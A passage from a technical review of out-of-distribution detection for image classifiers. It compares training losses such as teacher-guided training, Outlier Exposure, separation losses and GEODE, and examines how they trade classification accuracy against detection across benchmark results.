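Features can have a low effective rank on training data without being equally flat on OOD data. Yang and colleagues prove that distance scores fail if both ID and OOD features have almost no length outside the main class directions. But in their measurements, OOD images had more length there than ID images in 38 of 40 data splits, so some of the signal remained. With ordinary cross-entropy training, the Mahalanobis score reached an average AUROC of 91.2% on images from other domains, compared with 87.4% for the nearest-neighbour score and 81.0% for softmax confidence. This is consistent with the remaining signal, because the Mahalanobis score magnifies small deviations in low-variance directions.

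The severity of the collapse also did not predict where the Mahalanobis score would fail. Yang and colleagues use the other FPR95 convention, the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. This error averaged 25.6% over all eight datasets. It was 12.7% for colon tissue, where less than 1% of the feature variance lay within classes, and 52.2% for food, where 2% did.

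### Teacher-guided training

To keep the network sensitive to more than class differences, Yang and colleagues add a second task during training. It uses a teacher, DINOv2, an image model trained without labels on many kinds of image. The teacher's weights stay fixed. For each training image, the method takes these steps:

1. It computes the teacher's features $t(x)$ and subtracts their mean over the training set.
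2. It removes the part that lies along the differences between the teacher's class means. The remainder $r(x)$ describes how the image differs from others of its class.
3. A small extra network $g$ tries to predict $r(x)$ from the classifier's own features $h$.

The total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\big(1-\cos(g(h),\,r(x))\big),$$

with $\lambda=1$. For example, if the teacher's class means lie at $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$ around an overall mean of zero, an image with teacher features $(3.5,2)$ has the remainder $(0,2)$. The classifier can lower the added loss only by keeping information from which $g$ can predict that remainder. DUQ's gradient penalty also makes a network keep differences that the labels do not require, but here the teacher determines which ones. After training, an engineer discards both the teacher and $g$, so detection costs no more than before.

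Subtracting the overall mean removes whatever all the training images share, including what makes them tissue images, so the target does not directly describe the domain. For the method to work, features that track differences within the training domain must also respond to images from outside it.

Effective rank rose on seven of the eight datasets, from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue and from 4.5 to 47.0 on yoga poses. It fell from 79.0 to 64.9 on the waste dataset, one of the two without severe collapse. The detection tests used two groups of OOD data, one from other domains, such as house numbers and chest X-rays, and one from held-out classes in the same domain. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the eight datasets. The supervised contrastive loss, which tightens classes, is included for comparison.

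| Training and score | Other domains | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 91.2 | 72.4 |
| Supervised contrastive, Mahalanobis | 85.9 | 60.2 |
| Teacher-guided, Mahalanobis | 95.6 | 77.6 |
| Cross-entropy, nearest neighbour | 87.4 | 72.2 |
| Supervised contrastive, nearest neighbour | 82.7 | 72.7 |
| Teacher-guided, nearest neighbour | 92.4 | 72.9 |
| Teacher alone, Mahalanobis | 99.6 | 62.3 |

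The Mahalanobis error, measured by Yang and colleagues' FPR95, fell from 25.6% to 13.9% on images from other domains and from 70.1% to 59.1% on held-out classes within the domain. The teacher's own features recognised images from other domains almost perfectly but were poor at recognising held-out classes. The guided network did better than the teacher on held-out classes and better than cross-entropy on both tests, though it still missed or confused many held-out classes.

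ID accuracy rose by an average of 1.4 points across datasets, based on the best of three runs on each. The largest gains were on rocks, from 66.5% to 74.2%, and food, from 52.9% to 57.8%. Accuracy on yoga poses fell 4.1 points, from 84.8% to 80.7%, perhaps because the added task competed with learning fine distinctions between poses. Changes on the other datasets ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 2.4.

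The food baseline looks weak. Kornblith and colleagues reached 74.6% on all 101 classes of the same dataset by training only a linear classifier on frozen ResNet-50 features. Yang and colleagues trained the whole network, also starting from ImageNet weights, but reached only 52.9% on 67 of those classes. Part of the improvement may therefore come from DINOv2 making up for poor training.

When the network in training was itself a DINOv2 model, guidance raised the Mahalanobis AUROC on other domains only from 91.4% to 92.0%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between teacher and student. The small gain also suggests that the ResNet-50 benefited from information in the teacher's features, not merely from having more spread-out features. Comparing the teacher with a target that raises effective rank but contains none of that information would distinguish between the two explanations.

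More guidance was not always better. On satellite images, the Mahalanobis error for held-out classes was 51.4% with cross-entropy, 37.5% at $\lambda=0.5$ and 48.7% at $\lambda=2$. Preserving more of the variation within classes helps only until it starts to obscure the differences between known and new classes.

### How far the two views conflict

Both methods spread the encoder's features, Harun and colleagues with an entropy term and Yang and colleagues with a teacher, and both improved detection. Yang and colleagues measure distances in the spread features, whereas Harun and colleagues add a layer with tighter features and compute the score after it. That layer can separate known from unknown inputs only if the encoder has kept the relevant differences, so its performance depends partly on the spread features it receives.

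The choice of score accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. The energy score can't use variation in directions that the classifier ignores, whereas the Mahalanobis score can detect OOD inputs that differ from the training data in those directions. Scores based on clustering need reasonably tight classes. Liu and Qin note that these scores perform worse on an ImageNet ResNet-50, whose classes cluster less clearly, so their detector also uses feature length.

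The effect of the supervised contrastive loss depends heavily on the data. In Liu and Qin's CIFAR-10 comparison, replacing cross-entropy with this loss raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by 10 points. In the single-domain experiments, it lowered the AUROC by 5 points on other domains and by 12 on held-out classes. The training schedules and the exact forms of the Mahalanobis score also differed, but these differences are unlikely to explain the reversal on their own. CIFAR-10 classes range from airplanes to frogs, so telling them apart requires more varied features than telling six kinds of tissue apart. Those features are more likely to respond to an out-of-distribution image, even after the classes have tightened.

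Earlier work does not settle how tightly classes should collapse either. Harun and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Haas, Yolland and Rabus, on scaling features to length one, as evidence that collapse helps detection, while Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that features close to collapse harm detection.

A direct test would change only how compact the classes are, with the data, layer and score held fixed. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) comes close by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without a centre loss. Removing the centre loss raised average AUROC over three OOD sets from 93.7% to 94.8% and lowered ID accuracy from 93.4% to 93.1%. However, each figure comes from one run, and over five runs the version with the centre loss had a standard deviation of 0.85 points. The score also used a small network, trained on house-number images as examples of OOD data, to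 combine the Mahalanobis distance with two other signals, so it was not a pure distance.

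## Training with real or synthetic outliers

Nearly all the losses described so far use only images of the training classes, so they affect where OOD features land only indirectly. Other methods add outliers to stand in for unfamiliar inputs and train the network to treat them differently from the training classes. These outliers can be real images from another dataset or artificial points in feature space.

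### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed the best-known of these methods, Outlier Exposure, in work published in 2019. The network trains on ID images with cross-entropy and, at the same time, on auxiliary images of other classes with a second term. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write that term for an outlier $x$ as

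$$L_{\text{OE}}(x)=-\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c(x).$$

$L_{\text{OE}}$ is cross-entropy with a target that gives every class the same probability. Its minimum is $\log C$, reached when all the logits are equal. The total loss is $L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda L_{\text{OE}}$, commonly with $\lambda=0.5$.

The term acts on the outputs, so it controls features only in part. Its gradient with respect to an outlier's features is

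$$\nabla_h L_{\text{OE}}=\sum_c\Big(p_c-\frac1C\Big)w_c.$$

The coefficients again sum to zero, so for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 the gradient lies in the same 9-dimensional subspace as the cross-entropy gradient. In the two-class example with weights $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, an outlier at $(3,4)$ has the gradient $(0.995,0)$. Gradient descent moves it left to $(0,4)$, where the two logits are equal. The loss is just as low at $(0,0)$ and $(0,-7)$, although these points lie at very different distances from the classes.

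Training on outliers changes the features of unfamiliar test images only because the same network weights process both. Abrahao, who retrained many OpenOOD methods to compare them with GEODE, found that Outlier Exposure raised the near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 from 88.0% to 94.9% but lowered that of the nearest-neighbour score from 90.6% to 88.9%.

### Sampling outliers in feature space

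VOS and NPOS generate outliers as feature vectors, so they need no second image collection. VOS fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, with a shared covariance, and draws samples from the low-density edge of each Gaussian. NPOS finds training examples that lie far from their neighbours, at the edge of the data, and samples points around them, without modelling the classes as Gaussian.

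VOS samples vary most in the directions where the training features vary most, so if the classes have collapsed, the samples barely extend into directions the features leave unused. NPOS adds noise of equal size in every direction, including those.

In Abrahao's CIFAR-10 runs, the nearest-neighbour score reached a near-OOD AUROC of 90.2% with VOS and 91.4% with NPOS, compared with 90.6% for cross-entropy. NPOS also replaces the classifier with a contrastive head, so its small gain may not come from the outliers. CIDER, which uses a contrastive head and no outliers, reached 91.7%.

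### Moving outliers into the spare directions

Wu and colleagues add a term that acts on the features directly. Under neural collapse, the features of each class line up with that class's weight vector, so the ID classes occupy only about as many directions as there are classes. Their separation loss pushes outliers out of those directions. With $u$ for an outlier's features scaled to length one and $\hat w_c$ for the class weights scaled in the same way, it is

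$$L_{\text{sep}}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left|u^\top\hat w_c\right|.$$

The absolute value is necessary because the weight vectors of a fully collapsed network sum to zero, so the average cosine would otherwise be zero for every feature vector.

The two-class example shows how this loss differs from Outlier Exposure. Class A is centred on $(3,0)$.

| Outlier's features | Outlier Exposure loss | Separation loss | Distance to the centre of A |
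|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3.00 | 0.6 | 4 |
| (0.3, 0) | 0.74 | 1 | 2.7 |
| (0, 4) | 0.69 | 0 | 5 |

The Outlier Exposure loss is near its minimum at the short vector $(0.3,0)$, even though this vector points exactly toward class A. The separation loss is at its highest there, and is zero only if the outlier lies entirely in directions that don't affect the classifier's output.

A second term, $-u^\top\hat w_y$, pulls each ID example towards the direction of its class weight. The full objective adds these two terms to cross-entropy and Outlier Exposure. For the CIFAR experiments, Wu and colleagues took a partly trained wide residual network and trained it for another 50 epochs, adding their two terms for the last 25. The outliers were 300,000 images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. The table gives average FPR95 over five OOD datasets, in percent.

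| Terms added to cross-entropy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 3.36 | 37.77 |
| Outlier Exposure and clustering | 3.62 | 39.91 |
| Outlier Exposure and separation | 2.65 | 33.30 |
| All three | 2.49 | 29.47 |

Tightening the classes on its own made detection slightly worse, but it helped once the outliers had moved elsewhere. A version that pushed outliers away from the class weights by Euclidean distance instead of angle had an FPR95 of 43.2% on CIFAR-100, worse than Outlier Exposure alone.

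The separation loss needs more feature dimensions than classes. When Wu and colleagues trained a narrower network on CIFAR-100, with 64 feature dimensions and so no spare directions for 100 classes, the improvement over Outlier Exposure shrank from 8.3 points to 2.2. The improvement was also small on ImageNet-1K, where a ResNet-50 fine-tuned for five epochs had an average FPR95 of 56.7%, compared with 59.7% for Outlier Exposure. ID accuracy was 76.1% with the separation loss and 76.0% with Outlier Exposure.

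These experiments did not test distance-based detection, because the detection score was softmax confidence plus the average absolute cosine with the class weights. Softmax confidence alone did nearly as well.

### The gap between ID and OOD features

Wu and colleagues did measure how far features lie from the class means.

| Training | ID distance | OOD distance | Gap | ID cosine | OOD cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
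| Cross-entropy | 2.31 | 3.08 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Outlier Exposure | 1.46 | 4.91 | 3.45 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Full method | 1.47 | 6.18 | 4.71 | 0.98 | 0.31 |

Outlier Exposure alone produced about two-thirds of the increase in the gap between ID and OOD features' distances from the class means. The gap depends on the scale of the features, but the ratios of the distances support the same conclusion. OOD features were 1.3 times as far from the class means as ID features with cross-entropy, 3.4 times as far with Outlier Exposure and 4.2 times as far with the full method.

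The paper does not name the datasets behind these averages, although its feature plots use CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It reports an ID accuracy of 95.5% for the full method on CIFAR-10 but no CIFAR accuracy for the other two networks, so we can't tell from the table whether the wider gap reduced accuracy. The wider gap did not improve average AUROC on CIFAR-10, which was 99.0% with Outlier Exposure and 98.9% with the full method.

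Another measurement weakens the paper's motivation. Wu and colleagues conclude from a three-dimensional plot that Outlier Exposure leaves OOD features in almost the same subspace as ID features. But they also measured how much of the features lies outside the span of the class weights. For OOD inputs, this was 0.32 with cross-entropy, 0.83 with Outlier Exposure and 0.86 with the full method, so Outlier Exposure alone accounts for nearly all of the increase. A likely explanation, based on its gradient, is that equalising the logits removes the part of a feature vector that separates the classes but leaves any part outside the span of the class weights.

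### GEODE: shuffled features with a target length

GEODE, Abrahao's method, makes artificial outliers by shuffling the values of each of the 512 feature dimensions separately across the images in a batch, so one outlier combines values from many images. For example, if a batch contains features at $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$, shuffling can produce $(4,4)$ and $(0,0)$. It can also reproduce the original features, but with 512 dimensions this practically never happens.

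GEODE then sets a target length for each shuffled vector $\tilde h$:

$$t=s^2\,\alpha\,\bar r,\qquad s=\max_c\cos(\tilde h,\mu_c).$$

Here $\bar r$ is a running average of the ID feature length and $\alpha$ is 0.2 by default. With $\bar r=6$, the target is 1.2 for a vector that points exactly along a class mean, 0.59 at a cosine of 0.7 and 0.01 at a cosine of 0.1. The loss is

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\operatorname{mean}\big(\lVert\tilde h\rVert-t\big)^2+\lambda_{\text{id}}\operatorname{mean}\,\max\big(0,\bar r-\lVert h\rVert\big)^2.$$

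The last term lengthens ID features that are shorter than average. Abrahao uses it with $\lambda_{\text{id}}=0.5$ on CIFAR-10 but drops it on datasets with more classes after it sharply worsened detection on CIFAR-100.

The target is meant to imitate what makes real outliers useful. In a cross-entropy network, the auxiliary images used for Outlier Exposure had an average cosine of 0.71 with the nearest class mean, and near-OOD test images had 0.72, but shuffled vectors had only 0.10. Abrahao argues that the target length moves the shuffled vectors to the region where the real outliers lie. The formula does not support this, because OOD images in a cross-entropy network had 95% of the ID feature length, whereas the default target is at most 20% of that length.

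GEODE may work largely for a simpler reason. The shuffled vectors consist of entries from real training features, and the gradient flows back through them. Averaged over all shuffles of a batch of $B$ images, their squared length equals that of the training features:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\tilde h\rVert^2=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert h_i\rVert^2.$$

If the target were zero, the outlier term would therefore be, on average, an ordinary penalty on the length of the training features. A small target changes this only slightly. The penalty shrinks the features along the spare directions, because cross-entropy does not counteract it there.

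The features fit this account. Abrahao examined a version with $\alpha=0.5$ and without the last term. The share of squared feature length within the span of the class weights rose from 72% to 94% for ID images and from 65% to 93% for OOD images. Training with a plain length penalty and no shuffling would show whether the artificial outliers have any further effect.

### GEODE with the nearest-neighbour score

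On CIFAR-10 near-OOD data, the full method lowered the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC by 1.6 points, but the version without the last term raised it by 0.5 points, to 91.1%. The next table gives other AUROC results for that score, in percent. Its final column lists the cross-entropy figures that Ding and colleagues reported for the same benchmark.

| ID data and OOD group | Cross-entropy, Abrahao | GEODE | Cross-entropy, Ding and colleagues |
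|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, far | 91.02 | 93.05 | 92.96 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.45 | 83.94 | 82.40 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 80.40 | 80.59 | 81.57 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 93.05 | 92.07 | 93.16 |

GEODE beat Abrahao's own baseline by 6.5 points on CIFAR-100 far-OOD data, but the other baseline by only 1.5 points. Its advantage on CIFAR-10 almost disappears against the other baseline.

On CIFAR-10 near-OOD data, combining GEODE with Outlier Exposure worked better than either method alone, reaching 94.8% with the nearest-neighbour score, almost six points above Outlier Exposure alone. However, another table in the preprint gives 91.0% for a version of the combination without the last term, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

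### A nearest-neighbour score below chance

Abrahao reports that nearest-neighbour detection performs worse than chance after training with the method of Wu and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD data, nearest-neighbour AUROC averaged 14.38% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.66 points, compared with 93.8% for softmax confidence. On CIFAR-100, nearest-neighbour AUROC was 19.8%.

These figures come from Abrahao's reimplementation, a ResNet-18 trained with outliers from ImageNet. Abrahao promises to release code on publication, but the preprint doesn't link to any. Wu and colleagues used different outliers and never applied a nearest-neighbour score to their networks, so their paper neither confirms nor contradicts the result.

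The preprint explains the failure with a theorem. If ID features lie entirely in the span of the class weights and OOD features lie entirely outside it, the two are orthogonal, and Pythagoras gives the distance between them:

$$d=\sqrt{r_{\text{id}}^2+r_{\text{ood}}^2}.$$

When OOD features are orthogonal to training features and both have length $r$, every OOD feature lies $\sqrt2\,r\approx1.41r$ from every training feature. Abrahao argues that the nearest-neighbour score fails because this distance no longer varies.

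Detection can work even if all OOD distances are equal, as long as they exceed the ID distances. Suppose every OOD input has a distance of $\sqrt2\,r\approx1.41r$ and members of a class are 20° apart. A typical ID distance is then $2r\sin10^\circ\approx0.35r$, and the AUROC is close to 100%. An AUROC of 14.38% means that the ID input has the higher score in about 86% of ID–OOD pairs. If the OOD distance were constant at $\sqrt2\,r$, most ID test images would have to be more than 90° from their $k$-th nearest training example to produce that result.

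Abrahao concedes that the outcome also depends on how tightly each class's features cluster, and says the measured feature geometry confirms the required condition. The measurements cover feature lengths and the share of features within the span of the weights, but not distances within a class.

The theorem's assumptions did not hold in the reimplemented network. There, 93% of the squared length of OOD features lay outside the span of the class weights, but so did 39% of the squared length of ID features, so the two groups can overlap in the directions outside the span. If every feature had these average shares and the parts inside and outside the span lined up, an ID and an OOD feature could be as little as 35° apart, or 0.61 apart in distance after scaling both to length one. This overlap would bring OOD inputs much closer to the training data, but they would still be farther from it than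 two members of a class 20° apart are from each other.

A small group of unusual training images could reverse the ranking. With $k=50$, the value Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the score depends on only 50 of the 50,000 training images. If the separation loss gathered OOD features into a very tight cluster, and 50 training images that resemble the outliers ended up there too, every OOD input would have a closer $k$-th neighbour than a typical ID input has in its own class. AUROC would then fall towards zero, even though the average distance from OOD features to the class means could still be large.

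Several other explanations are possible:

- The ID classes may be much more spread out in the reimplemented network than in the original.
- Abrahao's formula for the score omits the scaling to length one. OOD features in the reimplemented network were about a fifth shorter than ID features, which could reduce their distances to short training vectors.
- The evaluation may contain an error. Reversing the sign of a score with an AUROC of 85.62% gives exactly 14.38%. The other methods have ordinary nearest-neighbour results, so such an error would have to affect this method alone.

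The distances measured by Wu and colleagues make a general failure unlikely. In their network, the average distance to the class means was 1.47 for ID features and 6.18 for OOD features. Two training features within 1.47 of the same class mean are at most 2.94 apart, while an OOD feature 6.18 from that mean is at least 4.71 from either of them. Because 1.47 and 6.18 are averages, a few training images could still be among the outliers.

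One reimplementation had a nearest-neighbour AUROC far below chance on two datasets, but the papers do not establish the cause or whether the original networks fail in the same way. Wu and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could compute the score on the original method and check which training images lie closest to the OOD inputs.

### Dependence on the chosen outliers

The benefit of real outliers depends heavily on how closely they match the OOD test inputs. Abrahao trained CIFAR-100 networks with two outlier sets and measured the AUROC of softmax confidence separately on each near-OOD dataset. The first set contains images from 597 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, and the second contains scenes from Places365.

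| Outliers used in training | AUROC on CIFAR-10 (%) | AUROC on Tiny ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.56 | 80.86 |
| 597 ImageNet classes | 77.38 | 99.92 |
| Places365 | 75.05 | 95.20 |
| Shuffled features (GEODE) | 78.45 | 82.41 |

The ImageNet outliers made detection almost perfect on Tiny ImageNet but had no effect on CIFAR-10, a difference hidden by averaging over the two datasets. Abrahao attributes the near-perfect result to the outliers and test images coming from the same source, so they share a visual style even though their classes differ. Scenes from Places365 also helped greatly on Tiny ImageNet, despite showing different content. The network may have partly learned to recognise how the benchmark images were resized, which would not help with new classes from CIFAR-10.

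Wu and colleagues used outliers from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of the same collection, so the outliers match the ID images in size and processing. This probably forces the network to rely more on content than on image quality. Outlier Exposure reached an AUROC of 94.9% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data.

The outliers' closeness to the training classes matters too. Abrahao sorted 29,850 outliers by their cosine with the nearest CIFAR-10 class mean and trained on one group at a time. Training on the 13,035 images with cosines above 0.85 gave a near-OOD AUROC of 94.5% with softmax confidence, slightly better than the 94.1% for the full set. Training on the 1,289 images with cosines between 0.5 and 0.7 gave 88.8%, barely above the 88.0% without outliers, and ID accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.9%. That group was a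 tenth the size of the first, so the experiment can't separate the effects of closeness and quantity.

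## What the changed objectives cost in classification accuracy

The changed losses described so far have reduced classification accuracy by between zero and about eight points. Part of this variation comes from the weight on the added term. A small weight can change the features while barely reducing accuracy, but as the weight grows, accuracy falls much faster than detection improves.

### Why a weak term looks free

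Let $L(\theta)$ be the cross-entropy loss as a function of all the network's weights $\theta$, and let $R(\theta)$ be an added term such as the centre loss. Suppose $L$ has a regular minimum, a point where its gradient is zero and its Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, has only positive eigenvalues. With $g$ for the gradient of $R$ at that point, a small change $\delta$ in the weights changes the two losses by approximately

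$$\Delta L = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta,\qquad \Delta R = g^\top\delta.$$

Training on $L+\lambda R$ minimises $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta+\lambda g^\top\delta$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\delta=-\lambda H^{-1}g$, and substituting this back gives

$$\Delta L=\tfrac12\lambda^2 a,\qquad \Delta R=-\lambda a,\qquad a=g^\top H^{-1}g.$$

The improvement in $R$ is proportional to $\lambda$, but the cost in cross-entropy is proportional to $\lambda^2$. The table gives both for $a=2$.

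| Weight λ | Fall in the added term | Rise in cross-entropy | Fall divided by rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 |

Raising the weight $\lambda$ tenfold lowers the added loss term $R$ by ten times as much, but raises the cross-entropy $L$ by a hundred times as much. The minimum of the combined loss $L+\lambda R$ satisfies $\nabla L=-\lambda\nabla R$, so lowering $R$ by a further 0.01 from there raises $L$ by about 0.0001 at $\lambda=0.01$ and 0.001 at $\lambda=0.1$.

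The number $a$ depends on how steeply cross-entropy rises in the directions that lower $R$. Suppose a network has two weights. Cross-entropy has a curvature of 4 along the first and 0.04 along the second, and $R$ has slopes of 2 and 0.2. Each weight contributes 1 to $a$, because $2^2/4$ and $0.2^2/0.04$ both equal 1. At $\lambda=0.1$, training moves the first weight by 0.05 and the second by 0.5, and each move lowers $R$ by 0.1. If cross-entropy were flat along the second weight, $H$ would have no inverse and the formula wouldn't apply, but $R$ could fall in that direction without raising cross-entropy. A centre loss can come close to this when it pulls a class's features together along directions that the classifier doesn't use.

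The same $\lambda$ can be weak for one loss and strong for another. Multiplying $R$ by 10 multiplies $g$ by 10 and $a$ by 100, so a weight of 0.01 on the rescaled term has the same effect as 0.1 on the original. The centre weight of 0.01 that some networks use therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.5 common in Outlier Exposure.

This calculation concerns training loss, which can rise without lowering test accuracy. If cross-entropy on a training image rises from 0.002 to 0.012, the probability of the correct class falls from 99.8% to 98.8% and the prediction stays the same. An added term can also raise test accuracy by reducing overfitting. A lower $R$ does not guarantee better detection either, since widening the angles between CIFAR-10 classes barely changed CIDER's results.

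The calculation also assumes that the loss has a finite minimum, which plain cross-entropy lacks when a network can separate the training classes perfectly. Including a weight decay penalty in $L$ can restore one. Even then, the approximation holds only near the original solution. It therefore works better for fine-tuning with a small weight on the added term than for training from scratch, which may end at a different minimum. It doesn't apply to methods that replace cross-entropy.

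### Four losses under the same protocol

Genç and colleagues compared cross-entropy with three losses that replace it: triplet loss, the prototype loss with a centre term, and average precision loss. They trained ResNet-18 networks on the OpenOOD data splits, with five runs per loss and dataset and the same number of epochs for every loss. Average precision loss ranks the images in a batch by their score for one class. If the three cats in a batch rank first, second and fourth by cat score, the precision at those ranks is 1, 1 and ¾. The average is 0.92, so the loss is 0.08.

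| ID data | Training loss | ID accuracy (%) | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 94.95 | 88.23 | 90.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Prototype | 95.06 | 87.87 | 91.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.56 | 88.85 | 92.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average precision | 94.93 | 88.80 | 92.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.10 | 80.94 | 80.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | Prototype | 78.18 | 79.95 | 79.85 |
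| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.00 | 76.95 | 80.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average precision | 77.21 | 79.32 | 77.68 |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.66 | 83.54 | 91.16 |
| ImageNet-200 | Prototype | 86.07 | 80.78 | 89.73 |
| ImageNet-200 | Triplet | 68.12 | 74.44 | 84.70 |
| ImageNet-200 | Average precision | 86.71 | 82.47 | 90.54 |

On CIFAR-100, prototype training gained 1.1 points of accuracy and lost 1.0 point of near-OOD AUROC. Both differences are at least about four times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Its far-OOD result was 0.6 points lower, which is within the variation between runs. On ImageNet-200, prototype training was worse than cross-entropy on all three measures.

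Triplet loss reduced accuracy more as the number of classes grew, by 1.4 points with 10 classes, 8.1 with 100 and 18.5 with 200. Genç and colleagues suggest that informative triplets are harder to form in a large and varied set of classes. The classification rule may also have lowered accuracy, because the triplet networks gave each test image the label of the single nearest training example. A linear classifier trained on the same features might have done better.

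These results give little evidence of how prototype training affects distance-based detection, because Genç and colleagues scored the prototype networks by their softmax outputs. They used the entropy of the class probabilities on CIFAR-10 and the highest probability on the other two datasets. Neither score can reflect any tightening of the features in directions that the classifier ignores. They used a distance score only for the triplet networks, and therefore describe their results as a comparison of combinations of a loss and a score.

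They decided against using the same detector for all four kinds of network on the grounds that it would need further assumptions, such as a density model. But a nearest-neighbour score needs only feature vectors, which all four produce.

Genç and colleagues also chose the prototype loss's centre weight by accuracy alone, which made the loss's effect on accuracy look small. This method favours weights too small to hurt the classifier, whether or not they help detection. The size of the feature space limited the centre term too, because the prototype networks for ImageNet-200 had 128 output features for 200 classes, which can leave no spare directions to tighten.

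### Accuracy in the OpenOOD benchmark

The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark covers a wider range of training methods, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of them reduce ID accuracy by less than one percentage point. Their figures support this for CIFAR-10, where nine of the 12 methods with a reported accuracy are within a point of cross-entropy's accuracy, and for ImageNet-200, where eight of 11 are. But on CIFAR-100, only five of 12 are.

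The table shows some of these methods. RotPred also trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated. Generalized ODIN computes each logit as a ratio of two learned quantities. ARPL learns points in feature space that stand for everything outside a class, and UDG clusters unlabelled images while training on them.

| Training | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | ImageNet-200 accuracy (%) | ImageNet-200 near-OOD AUROC (%) | ImageNet-200 far-OOD AUROC (%) |
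|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, softmax confidence | 77.25 | 86.37 | 83.34 | 90.13 |
| RotPred | 76.03 | 86.37 | 81.59 | 92.56 |
| Generalized ODIN | 74.46 | 84.56 | 77.28 | 92.33 |
| ARPL | 70.70 | 83.95 | 82.02 | 89.23 |
| VOS | 77.20 | 86.23 | 82.51 | 91.00 |
| LogitNorm | 76.34 | 86.04 | 82.66 | 93.04 |
| Outlier Exposure | 76.84 | 85.82 | 84.84 | 89.02 |
| UDG | 71.54 | 68.11 | 74.30 | 82.09 |

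Objectives that lowered accuracy did not reliably improve detection. On ImageNet-200, UDG lost 18 points of accuracy and detected OOD images worse than cross-entropy with softmax confidence. Generalized ODIN lost 1.8 points of accuracy and gained 2.2 points of far-OOD AUROC, but its near-OOD AUROC fell by 6.1 points. None of the nine methods tested on ImageNet-200 without outlier data beat plain softmax confidence at near-OOD detection.

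Some of the accuracy differences may come from the training recipes rather than the losses, because Zhang and colleagues used each method's official settings where they could. CSI, the compute-intensive contrastive method, had the largest drop on CIFAR-100, to 61.6% accuracy.

Data augmentation sometimes improved both accuracy and detection. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised accuracy on ImageNet-1K from 76.2% to 77.6% and the near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence from 76.0% to 77.5%. With ASH, a score that first removes the weaker feature activations, the near-OOD gain was 4 points.

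However, the benefit depended on the detection score. RegMixup, which trains partly on blends of two images, raised ImageNet-200 accuracy by 0.9 points and near-OOD AUROC with softmax confidence by 0.8 points, but lowered near-OOD AUROC with ASH by 3 points. A loss that lowers accuracy should therefore outperform both plain cross-entropy and a good augmentation recipe.

### Does higher accuracy bring better detection?

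Several earlier studies found that more accurate networks tended to detect OOD inputs better. If that always held, a loss that lowered accuracy would be at a disadvantage. But these studies often varied the architecture or the training data along with the training method. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) kept the architecture and training data fixed. It applied 21 post-hoc detectors to each of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, using eight OOD datasets.

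Among networks with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level reached by the original ResNet-50 recipe, average AUROC tended to rise with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Many of the networks below that level had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Above 76.2%, the correlation was −0.08, which is too weak to show that higher accuracy does much harm to detection, but does not support the idea that higher accuracy improves detection by itself.

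Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to strong regularisation. MixUp and CutMix, which blend or splice training images, compressed the features and narrowed the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD scores overlapped more. Detectors that rely on particular activation patterns were affected most, while scores based on distances or feature statistics were comparatively stable.

Accuracy also affects measured detection in a purely arithmetical way. If a network classifies a share $q$ of ID inputs correctly, its AUROC is exactly

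$$\text{AUROC}=q\,A_{\text{correct}}+(1-q)\,A_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ compare OOD inputs with correctly and wrongly classified ID inputs. For softmax confidence, Krumpl and colleagues report 90.7% and 67.7%. With these values, a drop in accuracy from 76% to 66% would lower AUROC from 85.2% to 82.9%, even if detection within each group stayed the same. The nearest-neighbour score, with 89.1% and 84.0%, would lose only 0.5 points. A loss that makes more mistakes therefore looks worse under softmax confidence than under a distance score.

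None of the 56 training recipes was designed for OOD detection, so the study does not measure how much losses designed for that purpose reduce classification accuracy. It does show that the choice of score matters, since the combination of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. The type of OOD data explained the largest share, 34%.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier removed the arithmetical effect by comparing OOD inputs only with correctly classified ID inputs. They evaluated 22 scores on VGG-13 networks, each trained with one of three objectives, and on fine-tuned vision transformers. One objective, Deep Gamblers, lets the network assign some probability to declining to answer. With it, the Mahalanobis score joined the leading group on some far-OOD data where other scores otherwise led.

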